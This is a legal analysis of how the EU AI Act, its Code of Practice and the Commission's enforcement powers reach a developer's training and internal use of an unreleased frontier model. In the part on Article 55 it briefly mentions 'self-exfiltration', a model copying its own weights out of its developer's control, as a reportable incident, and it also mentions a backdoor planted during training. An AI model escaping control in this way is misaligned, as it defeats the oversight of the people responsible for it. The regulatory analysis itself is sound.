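The guidelines do not explain what it takes to "affect the rights of natural persons". Sorting job applications with M would clearly qualify, since a hiring decision can involve discrimination or misuse of personal data, and so would monitoring employees. A company could thus trigger the duties on models by using a fairly ordinary recruitment tool, while an agent that automates AI research, which worries safety researchers far more, might meet neither condition. The condition concerns what the internal processes do to people, and a risk of future harm fits that wording badly, although one could argue that a dangerous enough model affects everybody's rights.

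### Three other routes into the Act

Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing on the market without relying on Recital 97. Placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and a 2023 EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation defines that phrase to include use in a trader's own business. If the phrase had the same meaning in the AI Act, a developer would place a system or a bare model on the market by making it available in the Union to its own staff for business purposes.

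Pistillo himself doubts this reading. It departs from the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between marketing something and putting it into service. The Act also refers to "use on the Union market" in one definition and "use in the Union" in the other, which suggests the drafters meant different things. It is also not obvious that a definition written for a law on commodities should apply to software. The company that makes a model already controls it, and the Blue Guide's general rule on own use supports the opposite reading.

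The Act could also apply through deployers, who use an AI system under their own authority. Article 2(1)(b), as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces it, covers deployers established or located in the Union, wherever the developer built the system. Pistillo suggests that a foreign company's engineers in the EU could qualify. But engineers normally work under their employer's authority, so the company seems the more natural deployer. If it employs them through an EU subsidiary, that subsidiary meets the condition of being established in the Union.

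Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The preamble lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and a research report written by an internal system is content. The provision can therefore apply even if no one in Europe has access to the system. Read without limits, it would apply to a system in California whenever someone in Europe relied on a paragraph the system had written, though a court might require a closer connection.

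The deployer and output routes both concern systems, so neither leads directly to the duties on models. Someone who relies on them still needs Recital 97 or the Commission's ninth example to apply those duties to the model itself. Otherwise, an authority could have power over the engineers' assistant but not over the model it uses.

The guidelines contain a related rule for models that one company supplies to another outside the Union. If the second company builds the model into a system and puts that system on the Union market or into service in the Union, the European Commission considers the model placed on the Union market too. The original developer is then the model's provider, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union, in which case the second company is the provider. The Commission says the rule is meant to ensure that all general-purpose models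 used in the Union comply with the Act. The rule does not address a developer's own use of its model.

### San Francisco, Dublin and Paris

A Californian company with no staff in Europe might build a coding agent on an unreleased model and let only its engineers in San Francisco use it. The company would not have put the agent into service for its own use in the Union, and it would not be a deployer there. If the agent only helps to design the company's next model, and all the results stay in California, the Act does not apply on any natural reading.

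The answer is less certain if the San Francisco agent maintains a chatbot that Europeans pay for. A regulator could argue that the agent's code is output used in the Union, even though it might run entirely on American servers. The regulator could also rely on the first condition in the Commission's ninth example, which requires a process essential to a product but does not specify where the process takes place. The words "in the Union" appear only in the condition about people's rights. But the Act defines placing on the market in terms of the Union market, and the other eight examples all refer to that market, so a court would probably expect some European connection for the ninth too. It is unclear whether having European customers would be enough.

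The case for coverage becomes much stronger if the company opens a Dublin office and gives its engineers there the same agent, which matches Pistillo's example of own use in the Union. The company might reply that the agent runs on servers in the United States, and the Act does not specify whether the user's location or the computer's counts. The Blue Guide's test is first use in the Union by the end user, which suggests that the engineer's location in Dublin counts.

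Many foreign companies employ their European staff through a local subsidiary. The parent then supplies the agent to a different legal person, which may itself be the deployer. The question of whether a company can supply something to itself would then not arise, because putting into service also covers supply to a deployer for first use. It would also be easier to argue that the model inside the agent has reached somebody else, although a court might treat the group as one business.

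Whether the duties on models apply depends on how the Dublin engineers use the agent. If they use it to repair the paid chatbot, the work meets the Commission's first condition. If they only use it to run experiments for the next model, the company can invoke the exception for purely internal processes and argue that the model is still in research use before marketing. The Act may cover the agent in both cases, but few of its rules would apply in the second.

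A laboratory in Paris that uses its own unreleased model cannot argue that the use is outside the Union, because it is established there and its staff work there. Whether the use counts therefore depends on its purpose. An assistant that helps the finance team with budgets would be a system put into service, but the model behind it could fall under the exception for internal processes. If the human resources team used the same model to rank job applicants, the applicants' rights would be at stake, and the model would count as placed on the market under the guidelines. The system might also be high-risk, since that category includes recruitment. If the laboratory had built and used the model only for scientific research, Article 2(6) would exclude it.

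In the remaining example, Pistillo imagines a foreign provider that develops a highly capable system outside the EU, uses it there to automate AI research, and sends the results to its staff in the EU, who use them. Article 2(1)(c) could still cover the company even though the European staff have no access to the system, because they use its output in the Union.

The company would gain little by objecting that it is not a provider because it has neither marketed the system nor put it into service in the Union. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign deployers, and the company uses the system under its own authority. It would have a stronger objection if researchers in California had checked, rewritten and combined the system's results before sending them. At some point the report becomes the researchers' work, and Article 2(1)(c) provides no test for finding that point. In either case, the model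 is harder to bring under the Act than the system, because Recital 97 requires the company to have put the system into service or made it available, and the company has only used it abroad.

The European version of Model M resembles the Dublin case. Suppose that from month 6 engineers in the EU office use M partly for research on its successor and partly to run a product the company already sells. The work on the product meets the Commission's first condition, so on the Commission's reading the developer places M on the market in month 6, three months before the release. A court that gave more weight to the wording of Article 2(1)(a) could reach the opposite result. The developer could avoid much of the dispute by withdrawing M from its EU office while its engineers elsewhere kept using it.

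## EU duties on general-purpose models that reach back into training

A developer that keeps a model away from its EU staff can still face duties that refer to the model's training. Article 52 of the AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk, sometimes before training ends. Article 55 requires them to address risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Both are hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), which leaves development before marketing outside the Act.

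### Notification within two weeks

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Recital 112 explains that developers can know this before training ends because they plan large training runs and allocate the computing power in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore tells developers to estimate the total computation used for training before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it does not, they should keep checking their actual and expected use of computing power.

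The guidelines give a formula for the estimate:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute and N is the number of chips. L is the length of the run in seconds, H is a chip's theoretical peak in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve.

Suppose M's developer trains on 50,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. In one of its worked examples, the Commission puts the peak of an H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At about 40% of that peak, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 50,000 of them perform 2 × 10^19. At that rate, 10^25 operations take 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

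M's four-month pre-training run uses about 2 × 10^26 operations, roughly twenty times the threshold, and passes the threshold in the first week. A company that reserves 50,000 chips for four months knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold, so on the Commission's approach the two-week notification period would start before the run does. If the period started only when M crossed the threshold, the notification would be due around day 20. A developer with 2,500 of the same chips would need 116 days to reach 10^25 operations and might not know until late in the run whether it would get there.

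The total also depends on what the developer counts. Under the guidelines, it must include post-training and the computing power used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge, and the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall below the threshold, although the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities. The guidelines also accept a 30% margin of error. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith could end up over the threshold at 1.04 × 10^25, and might discover this only during post-training.

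The Commission mainly asks for the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and an explanation of the estimate, so the notification contains little about safety. A developer that thinks its model is an exception can submit arguments with the notification, supported by achieved or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. Submitting arguments does not suspend the developer's other duties.

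The notification under Article 52 gives the Commission early information about a training run, but the article does not require the developer to wait for an answer before starting or continuing the run.

### Risks that arise before release

Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's FAQ lists four duties: evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing; assessing and mitigating systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The article's duty on risk assessment expressly covers risks at Union level that may stem from the model's development, as well as from its marketing or use.

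The preamble extends two of these duties across the model's lifecycle. Recital 114 says providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle", and Recital 115 says the same about cybersecurity but adds "if appropriate". For M, this could mean testing checkpoints during pre-training and protecting the weights from theft long before any customer has access.

The duty to report incidents could also matter before release. The European Commission considers that it covers serious security breaches, including two that could happen in month 5: theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

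The Act does not specify when a model's lifecycle begins. In its guidelines, the Commission says it begins with the large pre-training run, which it describes as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general capabilities. The smaller experimental runs that usually come first fall outside the lifecycle. Everything the provider does to the model after the large run starts, before or after marketing, belongs to the same lifecycle, and different stages of development do not count as different models.

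This definition weakens a developer's possible argument under Article 2(8) that every repaired or improved version is a new model still in development. In the Commission's view, further post-training of a model already on the market is work on the same model, and the provider must keep assessing its risks. Many commercial updates consist of such post-training. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for a model from a new large pre-training run, such as M.

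The guidelines require continuous risk assessment, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". Starting post-training or giving engineers access could plausibly be such a decision. But the lifecycle definition only establishes how far back the duties extend for a provider that has them, not whether M's developer already has them in month 2.

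### The promise to stop in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice goes further than the Act in describing when a developer should stop. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how providers can comply with Article 55. Pistillo notes that, under the chapter's first recital, providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks during development, before they market a model.

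Measure 1.2 applies this to the whole lifecycle. Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise not to continue developing a model, making it available or using it unless they find its systemic risks acceptable. The measure therefore covers halts to training, internal use and release. Internal use is included because the Code's glossary defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors".

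If tests of an M checkpoint in month 3 suggested that the finished model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, a signatory would have to decide, before continuing the run, whether the risk was acceptable. It might accept the risk because nobody outside the company had access and the weights were well protected. It might still reach a different conclusion about release, because the measure treats development, use and marketing separately.

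The signatory makes this judgement itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how the Code divides responsibility within a signatory company. Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign four roles, for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance, and to describe the division in its safety framework. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

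These measures may improve the decision, but the company that paid for the training run still decides whether to abandon it. The AI Office monitors whether signatories follow the Code and could dispute the company's judgement, but the run might be over by then.

Two other measures cover using one model to build another. According to Pistillo, Measure 7.1 requires signatories to describe in their Model Report how they have used and expect to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how they intend to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. A signatory whose engineers use M to design its successor should therefore test M for that ability and report the use. Neither reporting measure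 forbids or limits this use.

The published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Several leading developers have accepted a rule that could require them to stop a training run, though only based on their own assessment.

A company that has not signed the Code has made no such promise, but Articles 52 and 55 apply to it equally. The European Commission expects it to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, such as an analysis comparing its measures with those in the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and access to its models. A company that opts out of only the Safety and Security chapter loses the Code's advantages for that chapter.

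It is less clear whether Article 55 alone could require a non-signatory to stop training. The article requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not prescribe how. If a model were so dangerous that no safeguard was adequate, stopping the run might be the only mitigation left. A non-signatory, having made no commitment like Measure 4.2, could argue that better security or tighter access was enough. A signatory that broke that commitment would not automatically breach the Act, since the Code is voluntary. But it would have more difficulty claiming compliance with Article 55, because the Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code.

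### Whether the duties bind during training

The European Commission acknowledged the conflict with Article 2(8) before the Code was finished. Its 2025 question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says that "as a general matter" the Act does not apply to development before marketing. However, it says some duties explicitly or implicitly concern the development of models "intended for, but prior to, the placing on the market". Its examples are notification, the documentation of training and testing under Article 53, and the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. The AI Office expected discussions with developers to start early in development.

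The Commission promised further clarification. In April 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* reported the resulting uncertainty among organisations. The July 2025 guidelines defined the lifecycle but did not supply the clarification, as Orrick noted. The July 2026 amendment did not supply it either; it mainly postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

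If the Commission's answer is correct, M's developer has duties from month 1 because it plans to release M in the EU. The wording of Article 52(1) supports this, since a duty to notify once a company knows that a model will cross a threshold makes most sense before training. Article 55 also fits this reading, because a duty to mitigate risks from development is most useful during development. A lawyer could argue that these specific rules on models prevail over the general exclusion in Article 2(8).

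The guidelines also support the Commission's answer. In them, the Commission expected companies that on 2 August 2025 were only planning to train a model with systemic risk for the EU market to notify within two weeks of that date. In the Commission's view, therefore, a company could owe a notification before it started training. In October 2026, Arab48 reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, had said that the Act's rules cover the lifecycle of models.

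The main objection is that Articles 52 and 55 bind providers, and a company becomes a model's provider by placing that model on the market. M's developer has not done that in month 2, even if it already provides older models. Another objection is that Article 3(63) makes an exception for models in research or development. Neither this exception nor the definition of a provider mentions what the developer intends to do later. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, takes the narrower view that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

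The articles can be reconciled with the exclusion if the duties become enforceable at release but then also cover earlier development. On this reading, the Commission cannot enforce these duties against M's developer in month 2. When the developer releases M in month 9, it needs records of how it trained and tested the model, and a risk assessment that covers development. Recital 25 fits this reading because it requires compliance once a product of excluded research reaches the market, and Article 55's reference to development fits it too. If somebody planted a backdoor in M during training, the risk would stem from development but still exist at release, and the provider would have to address it.

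The notification deadline is hard to explain on this reading. If M's developer becomes a provider in month 9, either the two weeks expired months before it had any duty, which is unfair, or they start at release, which leaves little purpose for the wording on knowing in advance that a model will meet the threshold. That wording could still apply to a provider that keeps training a marketed model until it crosses 10^25. But Recital 112 refers to planning and allocating compute before training is complete, which describes a new model at least as well.

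Complying after the fact is also a poor substitute for some of the protection that Article 55 is meant to provide. A developer can write missing documentation in month 9, but by then it cannot protect weights stolen in month 4 or assess a checkpoint before continuing a run that has already finished. The European Commission has accepted a similar limit for models marketed before August 2025, whose providers do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data where they cannot redo past actions.

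The case for a duty that applies during training is therefore strongest for notification, which has its own deadline, and Recital 112 explains why that deadline can fall before training ends. The case is weaker for Article 55, because a reference to risks from development does not establish when the duty starts. Pistillo distinguishes the duties providers have before releasing models covered by the Act from the question of whether the Act covers internal use. He concludes that work before any internal use arguably falls outside the Act under Article 2(8). That would exclude most of M's training, at least until the developer places M on the market.

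The Commission's language is cautious. In its FAQ, it says in one place that providers must notify the Commission "when developing a model with systemic risk", but elsewhere it refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". In its guidelines, it "encourages close informal cooperation" during training, which sounds voluntary. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, dealt partly with security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models once they are on the market, according to Mondaq. The requests therefore give no clear sign that the office treats an unreleased model's training run as regulated.

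Under either reading, a developer that releases M in the EU as planned has reason to start preparing in month 1, because it will need the records in month 9. The disagreement matters more if the developer never releases M there.

### If the developer never releases M

Suppose the developer plans an EU release but decides in month 9 to keep M for its own engineers. If the duties bind during training, the developer should have notified the Commission around the start of the run and assessed M's risks ever since. But the Commission's answer covers models "intended for" the market, which M no longer is. The duties could therefore end when the developer begins long-term use of a model it considers too valuable or too dangerous to sell. If the duties instead depend on release, they never become enforceable for M.

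A developer that never planned a release would have no duties during training under either reading, but its intentions may be hard to establish. Product plans, investor presentations and contracts with customers could show that it meant to sell M, but a company can keep its plans vague or leave the decision until training ends. A duty that depends on intention is hard to enforce during training, when the authority knows least about the model.

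The developer's EU engineers use M from month 6, which could bring M under the duties without a release if Recital 97 applies to their assistant. In its questions and answers, the European Commission limits the recital's exception for purely internal processes to models without systemic risk. The example of internal use in its later guidelines does not include this condition. M exceeds the systemic-risk threshold about twentyfold, so under the view in the questions and answers, its developer could not use the exception, even if the engineers only did research on M's successor.

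This makes the case for covering M considerably stronger. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. If the engineers' assistant counts as a system put into service in the Union, M would be on the market from month 6, and its lifecycle would extend back to the start of pre-training. The company's decision in month 9 not to sell M would not change this.

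The developer could still challenge the result because the Commission bases the condition on a non-binding recital and the research exception in Article 3(63) might cover M.

### If the developer cancels the EU release in month 8

Now suppose that the developer has kept M out of its EU office. In month 8 it cancels the EU release but goes ahead in the United States. If the duties bound it during training, it may have broken the law in month 1 by failing to notify the Commission. But it is doubtful that the Commission could do anything about it, because the developer never became M's provider and could argue that a duty on providers never applied to it.

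If the duties reach back into training only once a model is released, a developer whose weights were stolen in month 5 could cancel the EU launch and never have to account for the theft under Article 55. Cancelling would keep M from European customers, which is the smallest part of the problem, but it would not recover the weights or stop engineers in California from using M to design the next model.

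The cancellation has less effect if the EU engineers have been using M since month 6. Under the Commission's view of internal use of a model with systemic risk, M was already on the market two months earlier, and the developer cannot undo that by changing its sales plans. The developer would also have to clearly exclude the EU in its terms for American customers. Otherwise, a customer could build M into a product for Europe, which would make the developer M's provider.

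A developer that cancels may also change its mind. If it released M in the EU in month 20, the duties would apply to the whole lifecycle, including the months before the cancellation. A developer that might return to the EU market therefore has good reason to keep its training records and risk assessments from month 1.

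## What the European Commission can order a model provider to do

The European Commission would examine those records. Article 88 of the AI Act gives it exclusive competence over general-purpose models. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms this. Articles 89 to 94 set out how the Commission can investigate a provider and what it can ask the provider to change. None of them mentions a training run or a developer's own use of a model, so the Commission's power to halt either depends on how broadly one reads Article 93, which covers measures.

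### From an alert to an evaluation

An investigation can begin with the AI Office's own monitoring, a complaint under Article 89 from a company that builds on another company's model, or an alert from independent scientists. These scientists sit on an advisory panel of 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to the Commission's *Article 90*. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that at least a simple majority of the members must agree, so a full panel needs 31 votes.

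An alert under Article 90 allows the Commission to use its other powers after informing the AI Board, which represents the member states. The alert itself places no restrictions on the provider. The panel has to give reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. Outside experts would struggle to meet these requirements for a model that only the developer's staff have seen.

Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and other information, a power it first used in August 2026. If the answers are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, without requesting information first. It must consult the Board in both cases.

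Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's access during an evaluation may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with this or any other provider in the previous 12 months.

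If the AI Office evaluated Model M after its release, employee-level access might extend to unreleased snapshots of M, because the Commission treats later post-training as work on the same model. It would be harder to extend the evaluation to M's successor, which comes from a new pre-training run. An evaluation only produces information, so the developer can keep training and using the model while the experts test it.

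Before requesting access or a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, for example about internal testing and safeguards. Less formal talks usually come first. In an FAQ on its new powers, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use the formal powers if those dialogues are not enough. M's pre-training takes four months, and an investigation that moved from talks to document requests to an evaluation could easily outlast it. But the Commission can skip some of these steps, because the most drastic measure in Article 93 does not require an evaluation.

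### The measures in Article 93

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of request, each "where necessary and appropriate".

**Article 93(1)(a)** covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a policy for complying with EU copyright law and a public summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The provision does not cover the duties on systemic risk in Article 55 or the duty to notify under Article 52. The Commission could therefore use it to obtain proper documentation of M's training, but not to make the developer assess M's systemic risks or protect its weights.

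This also weakens the Commission's position before a model is released. The Commission considers that the duties on notification, documentation and systemic risk can all apply to a model that is still in training. Even if that is correct, point (a) would support a request about only the documentation duty.

A request about copyright could interrupt training as a side effect. If a provider kept training a marketed model on works whose owners had opted out, the Commission could ask it to remove those works, and the provider might have to stop the run while staff cleaned the data. It could resume once the data was clean.

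**Article 93(1)(b)** lets the Commission order mitigation measures if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission does not have to prove that anyone has suffered harm or that the provider has broken a rule. Point (a) may omit Article 55 because the drafters expected point (b) to deal with systemic risk. But if a provider breached Article 55 by failing to report the theft of its model's weights, the Commission could not use point (b) until it had evaluated the model.

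**Article 93(1)(c)** allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, and sets no further condition. Read literally, the provision lets the Commission request a model's complete removal from the market without the evaluation and serious concern it would need to request a better content filter. A court would probably correct for this by applying the principle of proportionality, which requires an authority to choose the least restrictive measure that works.

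Under the article, the Commission can only request measures, but it can fine a provider under Article 101 for failing to comply. The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, and a provider willing to risk the fine can keep the model running.

Voluntary commitments under Article 93(3) could be more useful against training than an order. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. The commitments must concern measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but Article 93(3) does not limit them to measures affecting the market. A developer could offer to pause M's further training until it had improved its security, or to keep M away from research on its successor. Because the developer volunteered, nobody would need to settle whether the Commission could have imposed the same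 restriction. If the developer broke a commitment, the Commission could reopen proceedings under the procedural rules.

### What it would mean to recall a model

Even after the July 2026 amendment, withdrawal and recall are defined only for AI systems. Withdrawal is easy to adapt to a model, as it would mean that the developer stops supplying the model to new customers. Recall is harder to adapt because a model can reach people in several ways.

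If the developer runs M on its own servers and sells access, it can recall M by closing the accounts of customers in the Union. If it has licensed the weights to other companies, it has to make them delete their copies, but it can do so only as far as its contracts allow. If it has published the weights, recall is close to impossible. The developer can take down the official download and ask hosting sites to remove their copies, but copies on private computers will remain.

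None of these steps affects the copy that the developer keeps. The definition of recall for AI systems begins with "return to the provider". If that definition applied to M, the weights would stay on the developer's servers, where engineers could continue to use and train them. The definition also includes disabling a system that deployers already have. That could affect staff in an EU subsidiary, if the subsidiary counts as a deployer, but not the parent company's engineers abroad.

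### Three readings of Article 93

On the narrowest reading, Article 93 concerns only the market. Every measure in point (c) deals with supply to others, which fits Smuha's description of the AI Act, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, as "a product safety legislation at heart". This reading would also explain why the article mentions neither training nor internal use. But if mitigation in point (b) meant only restriction, withdrawal and recall, point (b) would add nothing to point (c). A defender of the narrow reading could reply that point (b) covers changes to the product customers receive, such as stronger refusals, identity checks or closer monitoring for misuse.

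Even on the narrow reading, the Commission could halt some internal use. It counts certain internal uses as placing a model on the market. If that is correct, an order restricting M's availability on the Union market would logically have to cover any internal use that placed M on that market. The engineers in the EU office would lose access to M, while their colleagues in California would keep it.

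Under the second reading, the Commission can treat a pause in training or internal use as mitigation if the model is already on the market. Suppose the developer releases M in month 9 and continues to post-train it. In month 11, an evaluation finds that the newest snapshot can break into well-defended networks and that thieves could probably steal its weights. A filter on the public chatbot would not prevent the theft, but pausing post-training until the developer has secured its servers would limit how dangerous the stolen weights could become.

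Several parts of the Act support this reading. Point (b) has no list of permitted measures. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks that stem from a model's development, and it would be odd if the Commission could not request what the provider must already do. The dialogue before an evaluation expressly covers internal safeguards, so the drafters did not regard a provider's in-house practices as outside the Commission's remit. The Code of Practice also treats stopping development as a response to unacceptable risk.

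The argument against reading "mitigation measures" to include a halt to training is that point (c) lists the prohibitions the drafters wanted, and all of them concern supply. If the drafters had also wanted a power to stop a training run, they could have added it there. A halt to training would also seriously interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU Charter protects, and "mitigation measures" is a vague basis for that.

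The definition of systemic risk is a further problem because, according to the text published by the European Commission, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". That fits a flaw spreading from a model into many products better than it fits a danger inside one company, such as an unreliable model doing research for its developer. The Commission could answer that stolen or self-copied weights would spread quickly. The definition also mentions foreseeable effects on public safety.

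The second reading is most convincing for a short pause tied to a particular safeguard, such as an instruction to stop until the servers are secure, which reduces a risk and then ends. Point (b) offers little support for an instruction never to train the model again, which is effectively a prohibition. Neither instruction would apply to a successor from a new pre-training run, because the evaluation concerned M.

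On the third reading, the Commission could use Article 93 before the developer markets the model. Articles 52 and 55 refer to events during development, and a duty that applies during training is of limited use if nobody can enforce it until later. Article 93 also refers to "providers". A company that already sells an older model is a provider, and nothing in the article expressly limits requests to that older model.

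This last argument would implausibly give the Commission more power over an established company than over a newcomer training an equally dangerous first model. Most of the rest of the text supports the opposite reading. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended scope article still covers only providers that place general-purpose models on the market. The research exception in Article 3(63) might leave the Commission with no model it can lawfully evaluate under Article 92, and a developer cannot withdraw or recall a model it has never supplied.

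The third reading is therefore the weakest for training and internal use, but it is stronger for release because the Commission now has a separate rule for urgent cases.

### Urgent orders

The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026. Under their Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures by decision if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the Act. It can act before opening proceedings for a fine.

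This is the clearest basis for stopping a release. If the Commission learned in month 8 that M's developer had never notified it of the training run, it could find an apparent breach of Article 52 and forbid the launch planned for month 9. The developer would reply that it did not have to notify the Commission because it was not yet M's provider. If a court agreed, there would be no infringement to support the order, and the Commission would have to wait for the launch and intervene immediately afterwards.

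The wording leaves unclear whether the Commission can act before a model's first release, because preventing a model from "being made available" could mean blocking a launch or ending sales that have already begun.

The Commission could argue that an interim order under Article 5(3) can halt training, because the word "including" shows that the market ban is only an example of the urgent measures available. But it would need an apparent infringement connected to the training, so it could not use Article 5(3) against a developer that followed every rule and still produced something alarming in month 3. In this respect the interim power is narrower than Article 93(1)(b), which requires a serious concern but no infringement.

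A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The European Commission adopted the procedural rules under two articles of the Act, which allow it to specify how it conducts evaluations and proceedings for fines. Neither the preamble to the rules nor their article on subject matter mentions interim measures. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* described the draft rules as procedural and said they created no new substantive obligations. Under the EU treaties, the Commission may use such rules to implement a law but not to add essential powers to it. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, itself gives the Commission the power to order interim measures.

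The Commission could defend the interim power in Article 5(3) as a faster way to impose the market restrictions that Article 93 already allows. That defence is reasonably strong for an order against release. It would fail for an order against training if Article 93 does not cover training, so the interim power is unlikely to add much there.

### Fines

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which for a company with a turnover of €40 billion is:

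0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The €15 million figure applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A young laboratory with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of 15% of that turnover.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages excluding annexes. The Commission can impose the fine within five years of the conduct, or of its end if the conduct is continuous. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

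M's developer might therefore receive a fine in year 4 for something it did in month 9. This could deter a company that expects to exist in year 4 and would mind losing €1.2 billion, but a company that believed M would decide its future might treat the fine as part of the cost of the project. The fine also cannot interrupt a run that finished long before, and it does not increase with each day of delay. The procedural rules mention periodic penalty payments when they deal with time limits, but Article 101 provides only for fines.

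### Pressure through models already on sale

The Commission may have more influence over an unreleased model through the products its developer already sells. Suppose the developer of M has an older model on the EU market and earns €10 billion of its €40 billion turnover in the EU, or about €27 million a day. If the older model accounts for all of its EU turnover, a complete ban on selling that model would cost the developer as much as the maximum fine after 44 days, and customers who had moved to a competitor might not return.

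The Commission cannot simply threaten to take the older model off the market to stop M. A measure under Article 93 has to be necessary and appropriate, and the older model may pose no risk that justifies removing it. EU courts can annul a decision if an authority used a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. A letter offering to leave the older model on the market if the developer abandoned M would be good evidence of such misuse.

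Commission action on the older model could lawfully affect M in several ways. The same servers and security staff may protect both sets of weights, so a security improvement requested for the older model would also benefit M. The developer might use M to write or test updates for the older model, in which case an evaluation of the older model could lead to questions about M. In a structured dialogue, the developer might offer a binding commitment on M to end an investigation into its main product, even if the Commission had not suggested it.

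This pressure works best on companies that need the EU market and have a compliance problem with a marketed model. It has no effect on a new company that has sold nothing in Europe. It would also be weaker against an established developer that expected its next model to be worth far more than its current European sales. That developer could leave the EU, lose the €10 billion and keep training in California. The marketed model's age also matters, because full enforcement against models marketed before August 2025 begins only in August 2027, according to PPC Land.

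### New powers over systems built on a provider's own model

The July 2026 amendment left the three measures in Article 93 unchanged but gave the AI Office much stronger powers over some AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the office exclusive competence over systems built on a provider's own model, with exceptions that include products under other EU safety laws, critical infrastructure and some systems for police and courts. This competence covers deployers only if they are the provider or belong to the same group.

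If M's developer provides an in-house assistant and its EU subsidiary uses it, the AI Office therefore supervises both companies. The Office must also notify national authorities before it restricts a system from "being made available or put into service" on their markets. That wording suggests that its orders can cover a company's own use of a system as well as sales, if that use counts as putting the system into service.

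The powers over the assistant and over M differ considerably:

| | M itself | An assistant built on M |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Documents, answers and access to the model, including its weights | Documents and answers, access to the system, and an order to preserve data |
| Inspections | No express power to enter premises | Entry to business premises in the Union, questions to staff, copies of records, temporary sealing |
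| Orders | Requests under Article 93 | Orders to comply, and the corrective measures of general EU product law |
| Urgent cases | Interim measures after an apparent infringement | No separate rule on interim measures |
| Money | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines, plus daily penalties until the company complies |

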